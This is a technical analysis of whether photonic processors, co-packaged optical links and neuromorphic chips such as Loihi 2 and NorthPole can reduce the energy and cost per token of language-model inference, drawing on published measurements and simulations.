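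Keeping all of the model's trillion weights in place would avoid reloading them, but it would take 15.3 million such arrays. At 900 square micrometers per weight, which Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume for microrings, the weights would cover 900 square meters, or about 12,700 standard silicon wafers.

### Processors that researchers have built

Two companies described working photonic processors in *Nature* in April 2025. Lightmatter's has six chips in one package, with four photonic cores of 128 × 128 elements that together hold 65,536 weights. It performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. It uses a shared scale factor for each block of numbers to preserve accuracy with low-precision converters. It ran the image classifier ResNet, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games. Liu and colleagues report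 that, without retraining, it reached 97.8% of the accuracy of 32-bit digital arithmetic on one standard set of images. *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (Dumé, 2025) reports that Lightmatter's team has also used it to generate literary text and classify film reviews.

The H200 performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations a second per watt and the Lightmatter processor about 0.8, so the photonic chip is less efficient by these figures. Lightmatter's figure equals one multiplication per weight per nanosecond. If the company counts a multiplication and its addition as one operation, and NVIDIA counts them as two, the photonic chip is slightly more efficient. The H200's power figure also includes its memory, while Lightmatter's 78 watts cover the processor but not the host server.

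PACE, from Lightelligence (also called Xizhi Technology), combines more than 16,000 photonic components in a 64 × 64 array with an electronic control chip. Liu and colleagues at the company report that it completes a multiplication in 3 nanoseconds with an average precision of 7.61 bits. Each input is either light or dark. PACE solves optimization problems by feeding its output back in as the next input until the output stops changing. Dumé reports that it took 5 nanoseconds on one such problem, 500 times faster than the best GPU systems.

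That speed has little value for generating text, where reading the weights takes milliseconds per token. PACE was also built for a task that reuses the same small matrix many times, which is the opposite of running a large language model. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes an optical machine that Microsoft researchers similarly aimed at both AI and optimization.

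Meyer and colleagues' processor is much smaller, with nine inputs and three outputs, but it does both the weighting and the adding with light. It recognized handwritten digits with 98.1% accuracy and was 72.0% accurate on 400 images from a harder set of color photographs. Rewriting all its weights takes 62 milliseconds, mostly because of slow control electronics. At that speed, the 15.3 million loads in the example above would take 11 days per token.

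The team projects a power draw of 2.5 watts, which gives 0.022 TOPS/W. Its comparison figure for the H200 is about 5.65 TOPS/W on 8-bit numbers, which assumes the GPU can skip many zeros. On these figures, the GPU is about 250 times more efficient. The gap should narrow with larger arrays, because converters account for most of the 2.5 watts.

### What the simulations found

*LightCode* (Tomich, Zhong and Englund, 2025) simulates a GPU working with a photonic unit during prefill. Its software assigns each operation to one of the two to minimize either energy or time. For GPT-2 and Llama-7B, moving the matrix multiplications to the photonic unit cut energy use by up to 50% at the longest prompts, which were 4,000 tokens for Llama. When the software minimized time, it often left the matrix multiplications on the GPU, and the photonic unit did not reduce latency.

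The study's hardware assumptions explain much of the latency result. Its formulas give the GPU about 120 trillion multiplications a second and the single photonic unit about 0.2 trillion, so the simulation doesn't rule out a speed gain from a much larger photonic processor. The energy result includes converters and memory transfers but leaves out noise, drift and calibration. The study also assumes a GPU uses only 0.07 picojoules per multiplication, about a quarter of Anderson and colleagues' figure, which favors the GPU.

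In *DxPTA*, Putra, Serunjogi and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that searches for photonic chip designs within a given size and power budget. They based the search on an existing design that encodes both inputs in light, so it can also run attention. With limits of 50 square millimeters, 5 watts, 50 millijoules and 10 milliseconds, the program found designs that used at most 26 square millimeters, 4.8 watts, 39 millijoules and 6 milliseconds. The models were small, designed for recognizing images and analyzing text, and run with 4-bit numbers. The results suggest a use in low-power devices but provide little evidence about data centers.

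In October 2026, Bhatta and Thakkar estimated the carbon emissions of six photonic designs running models of 12 million to 350 million weights. For all six, manufacturing emissions, spread over a three-year life, were at least as large as operating emissions, mainly because the designs use little energy in operation. For an H100, operating emissions were more than a hundred times larger than manufacturing emissions. Signaling with fast on-off pulses instead of graded brightness cut the photonic chips' operating energy by 91% but made them more than four times larger.

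Equipment dominates the cost of a token as well as its carbon footprint, so a chip that saves electricity by using several times more silicon could easily make tokens more expensive. Bhatta and Thakkar also warn that memory and reloading weights may reduce the gains for larger models.

| Work | Built or modeled | What it ran | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | Built and measured | ResNet, BERT, Atari games | Processor power, without the host |
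| PACE | Built and measured | Optimization problems | Time and precision |
| Meyer and colleagues | Built, with projected power | Small image classifiers | Chip, converters and amplifiers |
| Anderson and colleagues | Single-row products measured, energy modeled | Language models | Converters and on-chip memory, no weight loading |
| Tomich and colleagues | Modeled | Prefill for GPT-2 and Llama-7B | Converters, memory transfers and GPU |
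| Putra and colleagues | Modeled | Small image and text models | Photonic chip |
| Bhatta and Thakkar | Modeled | Models up to 350 million weights | Chip energy, plus manufacturing carbon |

None of these results measures the energy that a complete photonic server, including its memory and host processor, uses to generate a token with a large language model.

### Products in late 2026

Q.ANT, a company in Stuttgart, has made the most detailed product announcements. In June 2026 it ran a diffusion model, which generates images, and a recurrent neural network on its second-generation processor (Photonics Online, *Q.ANT Runs Generative AI On Photonic Hardware*). In September it made its programming tools open source (Photonics Online, *Q.ANT Launches World First Open-Source SDK For Photonic Computing*). On November 17 it introduced the NPU Gen 2+ and showed it running a large language model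 together with an AMD GPU. Commercial systems are due in the second half of 2027 (Peddie 2026, *Q.ANT brings Fourier transforms into light*).

The new processor adds the Fourier transform, which rewrites a signal as a mix of waves. The transform multiplies the signal by a matrix whose entries never change, so the chip never has to load them from memory. Standard language models contain no Fourier transforms, so a developer has to design or alter a model to use them. The gain depends on how much of the model's computation the transforms can replace.

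Q.ANT presents its processors as additions to ordinary processors and GPUs, not replacements, according to ServerNews' *Фотонные сопроцессоры Q.ANT NPU Gen 2+ ускорят работу ИИ* (2026). Any saving therefore has to be measured on the whole machine, including the GPU. Peddie describes the energy savings as potential and says developers will have time to evaluate them before the systems ship.

Lumai, a British company, makes inference hardware that uses free-space optics. ARIA, a British government research agency, will deploy it, according to Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*. The deployment could provide an independent test, but the agreement alone is not evidence of a lower cost per token.

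Neurophos, an American startup, is trying to shrink the optical elements. It says its modulators, which use surfaces patterned more finely than the wavelength of light, are about 10,000 times smaller than ordinary ones. Smaller elements would allow larger arrays, on which the claimed energy savings depend, but the chips would still need memory and converters.

Lightelligence has demonstrated PACE on optimization problems, not on language models. Liu and colleagues list manufacturing yield, packaging and long-term precision among the remaining obstacles to commercial use of photonic processors.

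Lightmatter has built the most complex photonic processor, but it sells optical links between chips, which are the production hardware listed in its *Building What Comes Next*. Harris calls the processor a look ahead at what may come, and says the problem to solve today is connecting millions of chips.

Patel and Singh concluded in August 2026 that photonic computing was promising but not ready for production use with the largest models. The announcements since then are consistent with that conclusion.

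### The developers' answer to the memory objection

Developers of photonic processors know that memory limits language models, and they have proposed several ways to address this. The simplest is to load the weights once and reuse them across a large batch, which Anderson and colleagues point out an optical array can do. A GPU also reuses weights across a batch, but it uses much more energy for each multiplication. The argument is sound for prefill and for very large batches, but reusing weights doesn't help with the KV cache.

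Larger arrays also help because they spread the conversions over more multiplications and need fewer loads. Anderson and colleagues found that splitting a model into a few chunks did little harm, but that the energy advantage stopped growing and then shrank as the number of chunks increased. Free-space panels and smaller elements are both meant to make arrays large enough that a model needs only a few chunks.

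They also argue that better electronics will help photonic chips, because memory and converters (ADCs and DACs) use most of a photonic chip's energy. But GPUs also benefit from more efficient memory, and Anderson and colleagues, like Epoch AI, expect digital chips to become about ten times more efficient every seven years. If the optical machine took ten years to build and its electronics did not improve, its roughly 140-fold efficiency advantage on a 530-billion-weight model would shrink to about fivefold.

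An optical memory would address the objection more directly. Anderson and colleagues write that many of the limitations would disappear if someone found an easy way to reread data as light. Nobody has found one, and Harris writes that there is no clear practical way to make even a scalable replacement for ordinary electronic memory.

Harris accepts the objection, writing that moving data would limit overall efficiency even if computing units used almost no energy. Lightmatter's answer is to move data with light as well and to keep improving photonic computing as models shift to 4-bit numbers, which suit analog hardware better.

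## Optical links between conventional chips

Optical links, which Lightmatter sells, can make tokens cheaper by reducing the power and equipment a network needs, or by reducing the time GPUs spend waiting for one another. The savings on power and equipment are small and fairly well known. Shorter waits could save more, but most estimates of that saving come from companies that develop optical hardware.

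### Why a model needs many chips

A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, and NVIDIA's B300, a Blackwell GPU, holds 288 gigabytes. The KV caches also take up memory, so the model has to be spread over several GPUs.

When GPUs split a model's matrices between them, each computes only part of a layer's result, and they must combine the parts before the next layer can start. Mixture-of-experts models add more traffic. For each token, a small routing network picks a few specialist subnetworks, called experts, often 8 out of 256. The experts sit on different GPUs, so the token's data has to be sent to them and back. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which this traffic took 47% of the time for one pass through a model, even over fast links.

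Prefill sends a lot of data at once, so bandwidth matters most. A batch of 2,048 prompts of 8,192 tokens each contains 16.8 million tokens. In a model that represents each token with 8,064 numbers, that makes 135 billion numbers per layer.

During decode, GPUs exchange small messages very often. In *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode*, Thürmer, Scotto di Perto and colleagues (2026) modeled a 5-trillion-weight model on 512 GPUs serving one user. The GPUs exchange data 513 times for every token, and the result of each exchange is at most 256 kilobytes per GPU. The delay before each message arrives therefore matters more than bandwidth.

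Today's GPUs use two networks. Inside a rack, copper wires carry 7.2 trillion bits a second to each Blackwell GPU. The network between racks, which is mostly optical fiber, carries about a ninth as much per GPU. Copper works only over a meter or two at these speeds, so the fast network usually connects just the 72 GPUs in one rack.

### How an optical link works

The sending chip's electrical signal drives a modulator, like those in a photonic processor, that encodes the signal in light. The light travels through a fiber to a detector, which converts it back into an electrical signal.

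The pluggable module that usually converts between electrical and optical signals sits on the front panel of the machine, 15 to 30 centimeters from the chip. The electrical signal weakens on the way, so the module contains a signal processor that uses power to repair it. Co-packaged optics does the conversion inside the chip's package, so the electrical signal travels a much shorter distance and needs no repair. The laser usually stays outside the package because lasers fail more often than other parts and technicians need to be able to replace them.

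| Type of link | Picojoules per bit |
|---|---|
| Copper, about 1 meter | 5 |
| Pluggable module with signal processor | 21 |
| Pluggable module without signal processor | 13 |
| Co-packaged optics | 12 |
| Lightmatter's Passage, its own figure | 4.3 |

These figures, which Bernadskiy and colleagues at Lightmatter collected, include the circuits that drive the signal out of the chip. Estimates for the optical parts alone are lower. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026) estimate in *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book* that a pluggable module uses 16 to 17 watts to carry 800 billion bits a second, or about 21 picojoules per bit. They estimate that the optics in NVIDIA's co-packaged switch use 4 to 5 watts at the same rate, or about 5.6 picojoules per bit. In IBM's *Computing with light offers two paths forward for AI*, IBM researcher Jean Benoît Héroux gives 5 to 10 picojoules per bit as today's level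 and less than one as the goal.

Copper is hard to beat on energy over the distances it can reach, so optics replaces it mainly on longer links. Bernadskiy and colleagues report that NVIDIA would have needed pluggable optics drawing 20 kilowatts to connect the GPUs in one 120-kilowatt Blackwell rack.

Some engineers doubt that co-packaging is worth the trouble because, as the table shows, removing the signal processor from a pluggable module saves almost as much energy. Andy Bechtolsheim, a co-founder of the network company Arista, still favored removing the processor in 2025, according to APNIC's *Co-Packaged Optics* (2025). Total energy use can also be large even when the energy per bit is low. A Synopsys manager quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *CPO Is Extending The Limits Of What’s Possible In AI Data Centers* points out that some modulators need constant heating.

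### From a bit to a token

Patel and colleagues describe a cluster of 200,000 Blackwell GPUs that draws 435 megawatts, including 17 megawatts for pluggable modules. That is 2,175 watts per GPU, including 85 watts for modules. The example takes its token rate from a simulation of 72 similar GPUs in *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, Carson and colleagues, 2026). In the simulation, 24 GPUs write answers at 3,490 tokens a second each and the rest read prompts, so the average across all 72 is 1,163 output tokens a second per GPU.

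1. Energy per output token: 2,175 W ÷ 1,163 ≈ 1.87 joules.
2. Link capacity: 85 W ÷ 20.6 picojoules per bit ≈ 4.1 trillion bits a second per GPU.
3. Power saved by co-packaged optics: 4.1 trillion × 15 picojoules ≈ 62 watts.
4. Energy saved per token: 62 W ÷ 1,163 ≈ 0.053 joules, or 2.8%.

At the electricity price and cooling overhead in Epoch AI's model, this saving is worth about a seventh of a cent per million output tokens. Links that used no energy would save only 3.9%. Patel and colleagues' own estimate is a saving of 2% of the cluster's power, because they keep pluggable modules in the network that connects the cluster to the outside world. The saving rises to 4% if the new switches, which have more ports, allow the operator to remove a layer of the network.

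The saving on equipment is a little larger. Patel and colleagues estimate that co-packaged optics lowers the total cost of a cluster by 3%, or by 7% with the simpler network. If those percentages apply to the servers and networking in Epoch's model, which make up 68% of the yearly cost, a token becomes about 2% to 5% cheaper. The optics for one switch cost $35,000 to $40,000 to make and replace modules that cost $72,000. But if the switch maker adds its usual profit margin, the buyer pays $80,000 to $90,000 for the optics, so the saving has to come from elsewhere in the network.

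### What faster links could add

Links could lower the cost of a token much more if they allowed each GPU to produce more tokens. Three simulations estimate this gain.

Madhavan and colleagues simulated prefill on four generations of NVIDIA GPU. They left each GPU's arithmetic and memory unchanged, quadrupled the bandwidth of its links, and extended the fast network to 1,152 GPUs. They used Lightmatter's product as their reference, and three of the four researchers also wrote Lightmatter's 2025 paper. The table gives their results for the B300 and a model similar to DeepSeek-R1.

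| Prompts in the batch | GPUs | Computing | Communicating, electrical | Communicating, optical | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 of 8,000 tokens | 72 | 16.8 s | 40.6 s | 10.2 s | 2.2 × |
| 64 of 128,000 tokens | 288 | 14.3 s | 35.5 s | 2.3 s | 2.9 × |
| 8 of 1 million tokens | 1,152 | 26.2 s | 39.2 s | 1.6 s | 2.3 × |

The GPUs compute and communicate partly at the same time, so the columns do not sum to the total. If optical GPUs cost the same as electrical ones, a 2.2-fold speedup would cut the cost of reading those prompts by more than half.

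The gain is much smaller for an operator who wants cheap tokens rather than fast ones. Optical links speed up the 128,000-token prompts only 1.25-fold on 72 GPUs in one rack, where there is little waiting, and 1.07-fold on 16 GPUs. Most of the advantage at 288 GPUs comes from avoiding the slow network between racks, which the operator could also avoid by keeping the work in one rack and accepting a longer wait.

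Madhavan and colleagues also simulated a service with requests arriving at random, which left no time to collect thousands of prompts. Total output rose by only 1% to 4%. The slowest 1% of requests got their first token 12% to 20% sooner, but their later tokens came more slowly because the decode GPUs were already full. They deliberately used few decode GPUs, so the test may understate the gain in a better-balanced system. The simulations leave out the cost of the optics and any delay or heat they add.

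Thürmer and colleagues, most of them at the British company Salience Labs, modeled decode on GPUs connected by switches that steer light directly from one GPU to another. An electronic switch takes about 300 nanoseconds to pass a message on, and an optical one takes about 10. In their model, the optical network produced up to 65% more tokens per second for each user and up to 119% more tokens per unit of energy.

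Both maximums are for a single user on 512 GPUs, with room for a conversation of 5 million tokens. For a second large model, the optical switches shortened the time per token by 34% with one user but by only 7% with 16, because reading the KV caches took up most of the time. Thürmer and colleagues took the optical switches' power figures from the company's projections. They also acknowledge that they underestimate computing time, which makes the relative gain look larger. On real Blackwell GPUs, many computing steps took 1.4 to 5 times as long as their method predicted.

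The largest claimed gains come from Celestial AI, an American company whose Photonic Fabric uses optical links to connect up to 16 processors to a box with 32 terabytes of shared memory. Ding and Diep (2025), who work there, simulated Llama 3.1 405B on eight H100s and found up to 3.66 times the throughput with the box attached. For a trillion-weight model on 16 H100s, they found up to 7.04 times the throughput.

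Much of this gain comes from memory capacity. Eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes, and the 405-billion-weight model takes up about 405 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, which leaves little space for KV caches and keeps batches small. Eight B300s hold 2,304 gigabytes, so newer GPUs remove part of the problem without optics. The simulation also treats the eight connected GPUs as one large processor with no traffic between them. Ding and Diep checked their simulator against real H100s and H200s and found an average error of 7.6%, but this check does not test the optical system.

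The reported energy savings of 60% to 90% apply to moving data during training. They depend largely on the assumptions that an optical transceiver uses 5 picojoules per bit and a conventional network adapter uses 65.

### Co-packaged optics in use

NVIDIA announced full production of its co-packaged Ethernet switch on August 14, 2026, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达官宣CPO交换机全面量产！硅光新时代来了？* (2026). The company claims five times the power efficiency of a network with pluggable modules and 75% fewer lasers (张, in *英伟达CPO交换机全面量产，AI数据中心迈入“硅光时代”！*). Patel and colleagues estimate a 1.3-fold to 1.9-fold improvement for a whole network, including the switches' own electronics.

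In November the cloud company Lambda announced that it had connected more than 10,000 Blackwell GPUs in Quebec through NVIDIA's co-packaged switches. The two companies call it the first large deployment to run production AI work (Rojas, 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*). ServerNews reports in *Lambda развернула CPO-коммутаторы NVIDIA Quantum-X* (2026) that rack-level delay fell by about 4% and bandwidth stayed comparable to that of pluggable modules.

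Lambda had installed its first such switch by June, and it reportedly saves up to 3 kilowatts per rack (TechNews' *每機櫃可省 3kW 功耗！Lambda 開箱輝達首款 CPO 交換器* (2026)). A rack of these GPUs draws about 135 kilowatts, so the saving is up to roughly 2%, close to Patel and colleagues' estimate. None of these reports includes a figure for the change in cost per token.

Adoption may be slow. Patel and colleagues expected few large cloud companies to switch soon, because a faulty part inside the package is harder to repair and the buyer can no longer make module suppliers compete with each other. Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production* reports that TrendForce analysts see manufacturing yields, silicon photonics capacity and advanced packaging as possible limits on growth.

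### Why optical computing companies turned to links

Like Lightmatter, Salience Labs started out with photonic processors and has since moved to optical links, where it works on switches. IBM has also chosen optical links over optical computing in its research. "We're not using light to do computation," Héroux says of the work.

Sending one 8-bit number through a pluggable link takes about 168 picojoules, several hundred times the 0.3 picojoules a GPU uses for a multiplication, so there is far more energy to save per number in links than in multiplication. Copper links also work over shorter distances as data rates rise, while fiber still reaches across a building.

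A link is also easier to build than a photonic processor because it only has to distinguish two or four levels of brightness, rather than a hundred or more. Customers can keep their GPUs and most of their software. Links and photonic processors share much of their technology. Lightmatter's links, for example, use microring modulators and interferometers, the same kinds of component that other designers use to hold weights.

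Buyers are also ready to pay for optical links. Celestial AI expects its sales to reach a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of 2028. Patel and colleagues attribute this forecast mainly to links for Amazon's Trainium 4 chip. Optical links make economic sense first where data has to travel far and electronics already uses a lot of energy to move it.

### Whether links support the forecast

GPUs still do all the multiplying in a system with optical links, so any gains from the links are improvements to GPU systems. Successful links make it slightly less likely that photonic processors will make tokens cheaper, because they lower the cost that a photonic processor has to beat.

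A looser forecast that hardware using light will lower token prices is probably correct. Current evidence best supports a saving of a few percent, and networks that span several racks might add to that for very large models and long prompts. But a forecaster who also projects the past improvement of GPU systems forward would count some of this saving twice, since better networks are part of that improvement.

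Optical links could still help photonic processors indirectly. Mass-producing modulators, lasers and optical packaging for links should make these parts cheaper and more reliable, and photonic processors need many of them. This would not solve the processors' converter and memory problems.

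## Neuromorphic chips

Fetching numbers from memory takes more energy than multiplying them, a problem that photonic processors leave unsolved. Designers of neuromorphic chips start from this problem and copy two features of the brain. A neuron stores its connection strengths where it uses them, and it does little until a signal arrives. These features save energy in different ways, and a chip can have one without the other.

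### Where the savings come from

Placing memory beside the computing units shortens the distance each weight travels. Going by the A100 measurements that Karfakis and colleagues collected, a chip that kept all its weights in its cores' memory would use about an eighth of the energy to fetch them, regardless of how many of its units were active.

In event-driven computing, a unit does arithmetic only when a signal reaches it. A zero sends no signal, so the chip skips reading the weight and multiplying by it. One zero input can save thousands of multiplications, because each input is normally multiplied by a whole column of weights.

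A simple formula gives the energy of such a chip:

energy per token = (active signals × energy per signal) + idle power × time

An active signal is a nonzero value that one unit sends to others. The energy per signal is what the chip uses to deliver it, read the weights on its connections and add the results. Idle power is what the chip draws even when no signals arrive.

Suppose a chip has 100,000 units, each signal takes 10 nanojoules, and idle power is 0.7 watts. If every unit sends one signal per token, the signals take 1 millijoule. The table shows the total energy per token when some units stay silent, for a chip that takes 0.1 milliseconds per token and for one that takes 1 millisecond.

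| Units that send a signal | Signals, mJ | Total at 0.1 ms per token, mJ | Total at 1 ms per token, mJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.70 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

When 90% of the units are silent, the fast chip uses a sixth of the energy it would otherwise need. The slow chip still uses about half, because it spends most of its time waiting.

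### Spiking, many-core and near-memory chips

People often credit results from one neuromorphic chip to all of them, although the chips differ a great deal.

Loihi 2 is an Intel research processor with 120 cores, each with its own memory. One chip holds up to a million artificial neurons and 120 million connections. Intel designed it for spiking neural networks, which typically communicate in on-off pulses, but its signals can also carry whole numbers of up to 32 bits.

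SpiNNaker2 has 152 small, programmable Arm cores, the type of processor found in phones. The cores work mainly when events arrive. The Dresden company Sparxity, called SpiNNcloud until October 2026, sells the chip.

IBM's NorthPole uses ordinary low-precision numbers instead of spikes. Its 256 cores hold all the weights and the KV cache in 192 megabytes of on-chip memory. Its savings come from keeping this data on the chip, which is why Patel and Singh class it as a near-memory chip. A good result on NorthPole therefore isn't evidence that spikes help.

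### Changing a language model to fit

Standard language models are poorly suited to event-driven chips because few of the values passed between their layers are zero, so researchers modify the models.

*Spike-driven Large Language Model* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for converting trained models to use spikes. The method rounds each value to a 4-bit whole number from 0 to 15 and sends it as that many spikes, so a 7 becomes seven spikes spread over 15 time steps. Each spike makes the receiving units add a weight, and seven additions give the same answer as multiplying by 7.

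This basic version saves little work. In one set of attention layers in Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta, the average value needed 7.52 pulses, so more than seven additions replaced each multiplication. Xu and colleagues then allowed negative pulses as well as positive ones. Most values lie near zero and now needed only a few pulses, so the average fell to 1.78. The number of time steps fell from 15 to 8.

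The converted spiking model averaged 66.4% on six question-answering tests, compared with 70.4% for the original model and 59.7% for QuaRot, a conventional 4-bit method that the conversion builds on. In a separate comparison, DuQuant, a stronger conventional method, scored about the same as the spiking model (60.6% against 61.1%).

Sending fewer pulses reduces accuracy. When Xu and colleagues set roughly the lower half of the values in the attention layers to zero, the number of pulses fell to about one per value and the score fell to 61.2%.

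Harder tasks need more time steps. The next table gives scores for Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Version of the model | Bits per weight | Time steps | Math score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | full precision | none | 48.6% |
| Spiking | 4 | 8 | 18.8% |
| Spiking | 4 | 16 | 31.8% |
| Spiking | 6 | 32 | 46.6% |

The eight-step version loses more than half of the model's math ability. The 32-step version keeps nearly all of it, but each extra step requires more pulses and additions.

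Other researchers redesign attention. Standard attention multiplies two sets of numbers and applies softmax, a function that turns the results into shares adding up to one. Spikformer, an image-recognition model, represents the numbers as spikes and drops softmax, which removes the multiplications. SpikeGPT uses spikes for text, with a form of attention that keeps a running summary of earlier tokens instead of processing them all again. According to Patel and Singh, its developers reported about five times lower energy use on suitable hardware. Its two versions have only 46 million and 216 million weights.

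A third approach is to build a model that doesn't use matrix multiplication. Each weight is −1, 0 or +1 (with one shared scale factor), so the chip subtracts a value, skips it or adds it. The model also replaces the KV cache with a running summary of fixed size, so long conversations don't take up more memory as they do in ordinary models. The drawback is that developers have to train the model from scratch, because they can't convert an existing one this way.

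### A small language model on Loihi 2

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran a model of this multiplication-free type with 370 million weights. They gave each of its 24 blocks its own Loihi 2 chip and served one user at a time. They report preliminary results of up to three times the throughput at half the energy, compared with a transformer (the standard design for language models) on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano. The Jetson is a small computer for devices such as robots and cameras.

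| | Loihi 2, 370 million weights | Jetson, Llama-type model with 400 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, tokens per second | 41.5 | 12.8–15.2 |
| Writing, millijoules per token | 405 | 719–1,200 |
| Reading, tokens per second | 6,632 | 849–3,153 |
| Reading, millijoules per token | 3.7 | 6.8–11.7 |

The Jetson figures vary with the length of the text, which ranged from 500 to 16,000 tokens. The Loihi 2 figures stay constant because the running summary never grows. Loihi 2 also started answering a 500-token prompt in 99 milliseconds, compared with 659 for the Jetson.

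The comparison favors Loihi 2 because the Jetson's models stored each weight in 16 bits, while the Loihi 2 model used three-valued weights. Running 4-bit versions of the Jetson's models would have cut the weight data it had to read to a quarter and might have closed much of the gap.

The Loihi 2 model was also weaker, averaging 39.6% on six language tests, compared with 41.1% for a transformer of the same size and 51.1% for Qwen2.5, a slightly larger model that the team also ran on the Jetson. Abreu and colleagues attribute most of Qwen2.5's lead to better training.

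The researchers measured 405 millijoules per written token on the 24 chips, excluding the output layer, which would need seven more chips. That is almost seven times their earlier estimate of 59 millijoules, which came from a single chip and so left out communication between chips. They expect further optimization to bring the real figure closer to the estimate.

The two measured modes make it possible to estimate both parts of the energy formula. In reading, a new token enters at every step, so all the chips work at once and a token comes out every 0.15 milliseconds. In writing, the model must finish one token before it starts the next, which takes 24.1 milliseconds. If a token causes the same signals in both modes, then:

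1. Idle power ≈ (405 − 3.7) mJ ÷ (24.1 − 0.15) ms ≈ 16.8 watts, or 0.7 watts per chip.
2. Signals per token ≈ 3.7 mJ − 16.8 W × 0.15 ms ≈ 1.2 millijoules.

The signals account for about a third of the energy used to read tokens but only 0.3% of the energy used to write them. Almost all the energy for writing a token goes to chips waiting for their turn to compute, so a sparser model would save almost no energy until idle power falls or other users' requests keep those chips busy.

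Abreu and colleagues also report that Loihi 2 used at least 14 times less energy per written token than an H100. But the H100 was mostly unused in that test. It wrote 13.4 tokens a second at 10.1 joules each, so it drew about 135 watts, roughly what a GPU rated at 700 watts draws when idle. IBM's researchers got 406 tokens a second from an H100 with a model eight times larger, also for one user. When both chips ran the same model to read long texts, a task that can keep a GPU's arithmetic units busy, the H100 used a quarter of Loihi 2's energy.

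### NorthPole in 2024 and 2025

*Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) reports IBM's best-known result. IBM ran a model with 3 billion weights on 16 NorthPole cards in one server, with each of the model's 14 layers on its own card and the output layer on the last two. The server handled 28 users, each with 1,024 tokens of prompt and 1,024 of answer. It produced 28,356 tokens a second, which is less than a millisecond per token for each user. The cards drew 672 watts, or about 24 millijoules per token.

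IBM's researchers published a headline energy advantage of 72.7 times over an H100 serving one user. They measured the power of their own cards but assumed that every GPU drew its full rated power at every batch size, which they acknowledge may understate the GPUs' efficiency. Adiletta and colleagues found that an H100 draws about 34% of its rated power during decode. At that level, the advantage would be about 25 times.

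NorthPole did this with an older manufacturing process than the GPUs (12 nanometers against 4 to 7), so a modern version could be more efficient. Appuswamy and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the bandwidth of the on-chip memory and secondarily to the use of 4-bit numbers.

In November 2025, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues described a larger system, with 288 cards in one rack, in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*. A model with 8 billion weights needed 84 of the cards and served 28 users at 2.8 milliseconds per token, with a total throughput of 10,341 tokens a second. After two weeks of further training on eight H100s, its accuracy matched the original model's on 19 benchmarks.

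The six servers that ran the model drew 10.0 kilowatts, so each token took about 1 joule. That is some 40 times the 2024 figure, though the model is less than three times larger. Part of the difference comes from counting the power of whole servers instead of just the cards, which drew less than half of the 10 kilowatts. The rest comes mostly from spreading the same 28 users over 84 cards, which cut the output of each card from 1,772 to 123 tokens a second.

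In IBM's own measurements, an H100 GPU serving 16 users with the 3-billion-weight model used at most 0.21 joules per token. If energy grows in proportion to model size and the GPU accounts for about 60% of its server's energy, an H100 server would use about 0.9 joules per token for the larger model. By this rough estimate, the two systems use about the same energy per token, while NorthPole answers each user several times faster.

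### Energy figures based on operation counts

Xu and colleagues estimated the energy use of the 2026 spiking model by counting each type of operation and multiplying each count by the energy per operation, not by measuring it on a neuromorphic chip. They report 0.67 joules for the spiking Llama 2 7B, 3.97 for a conventional 4-bit version and 31.77 for the original.

The sixfold advantage over the 4-bit version comes mostly from the energy assumed for each operation. The spiking model does 0.75 trillion operations and the 4-bit version 0.86 trillion, only 15% more. The estimate assumes 0.9 picojoules for an addition and 4.6 for a multiplication followed by an addition, which are figures for 32-bit arithmetic on old 45-nanometer chips. It leaves out memory reads, communication and idle power, which dominated the measurements on Loihi 2.

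The original model's 6.91 trillion operations for 1,000 tokens equal about one operation per weight per token. The spiking version's estimated 0.67 joules therefore comes to roughly 0.1 picojoules per weight per token. This is about a hundredth of the 10 picojoules per weight measured on the neuromorphic chip Loihi 2 when reading, its more efficient mode.

Xu and colleagues say that researchers use such estimates to compare algorithms qualitatively, which is reasonable. The estimated savings are also smaller for the versions that keep the model's abilities. By their count, the 32-step Llama 3 8B needs 4.58 joules and a conventional 6-bit version needs 10.31, a little over twice as much.

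| Experiment | Model size | Baseline | Users at once | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abreu and colleagues | 370 million | Jetson with 16-bit models | 1 | Measured on 24 chips, without the output layer |
| Appuswamy and colleagues | 3 billion | Four types of GPU with 4-bit weights | 28 on NorthPole, 1 to 64 on GPUs | Measured for NorthPole cards, rated power for GPUs |
| DeBole and colleagues | 8 billion | None for energy | 28 | Measured for whole servers |
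| Xu and colleagues | 7 to 14 billion | Conventional low-precision models | Not applicable | Calculated from operation counts |

### How many chips a large model needs

Keeping every weight beside a computing unit means buying enough chips to hold the whole model. Each weight takes up one connection, and a Loihi 2 chip has 120 million of them. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs:

1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 120,000,000 ≈ 8,333 chips

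Intel's largest Loihi 2 machine, Hala Point, has 1,152 chips, so the model would fill more than seven machines that size. At 4 bits per weight, the same model fits in the memory of two NVIDIA B300 GPUs.

The real number would be higher, because Abreu and colleagues needed 31 chips for 370 million weights, including the planned output layer, or about 12 million weights per chip. At that density, a trillion weights would take about 84,000 chips. At the 0.7 watts per chip estimated above, those chips would draw 59 kilowatts before processing any signals.

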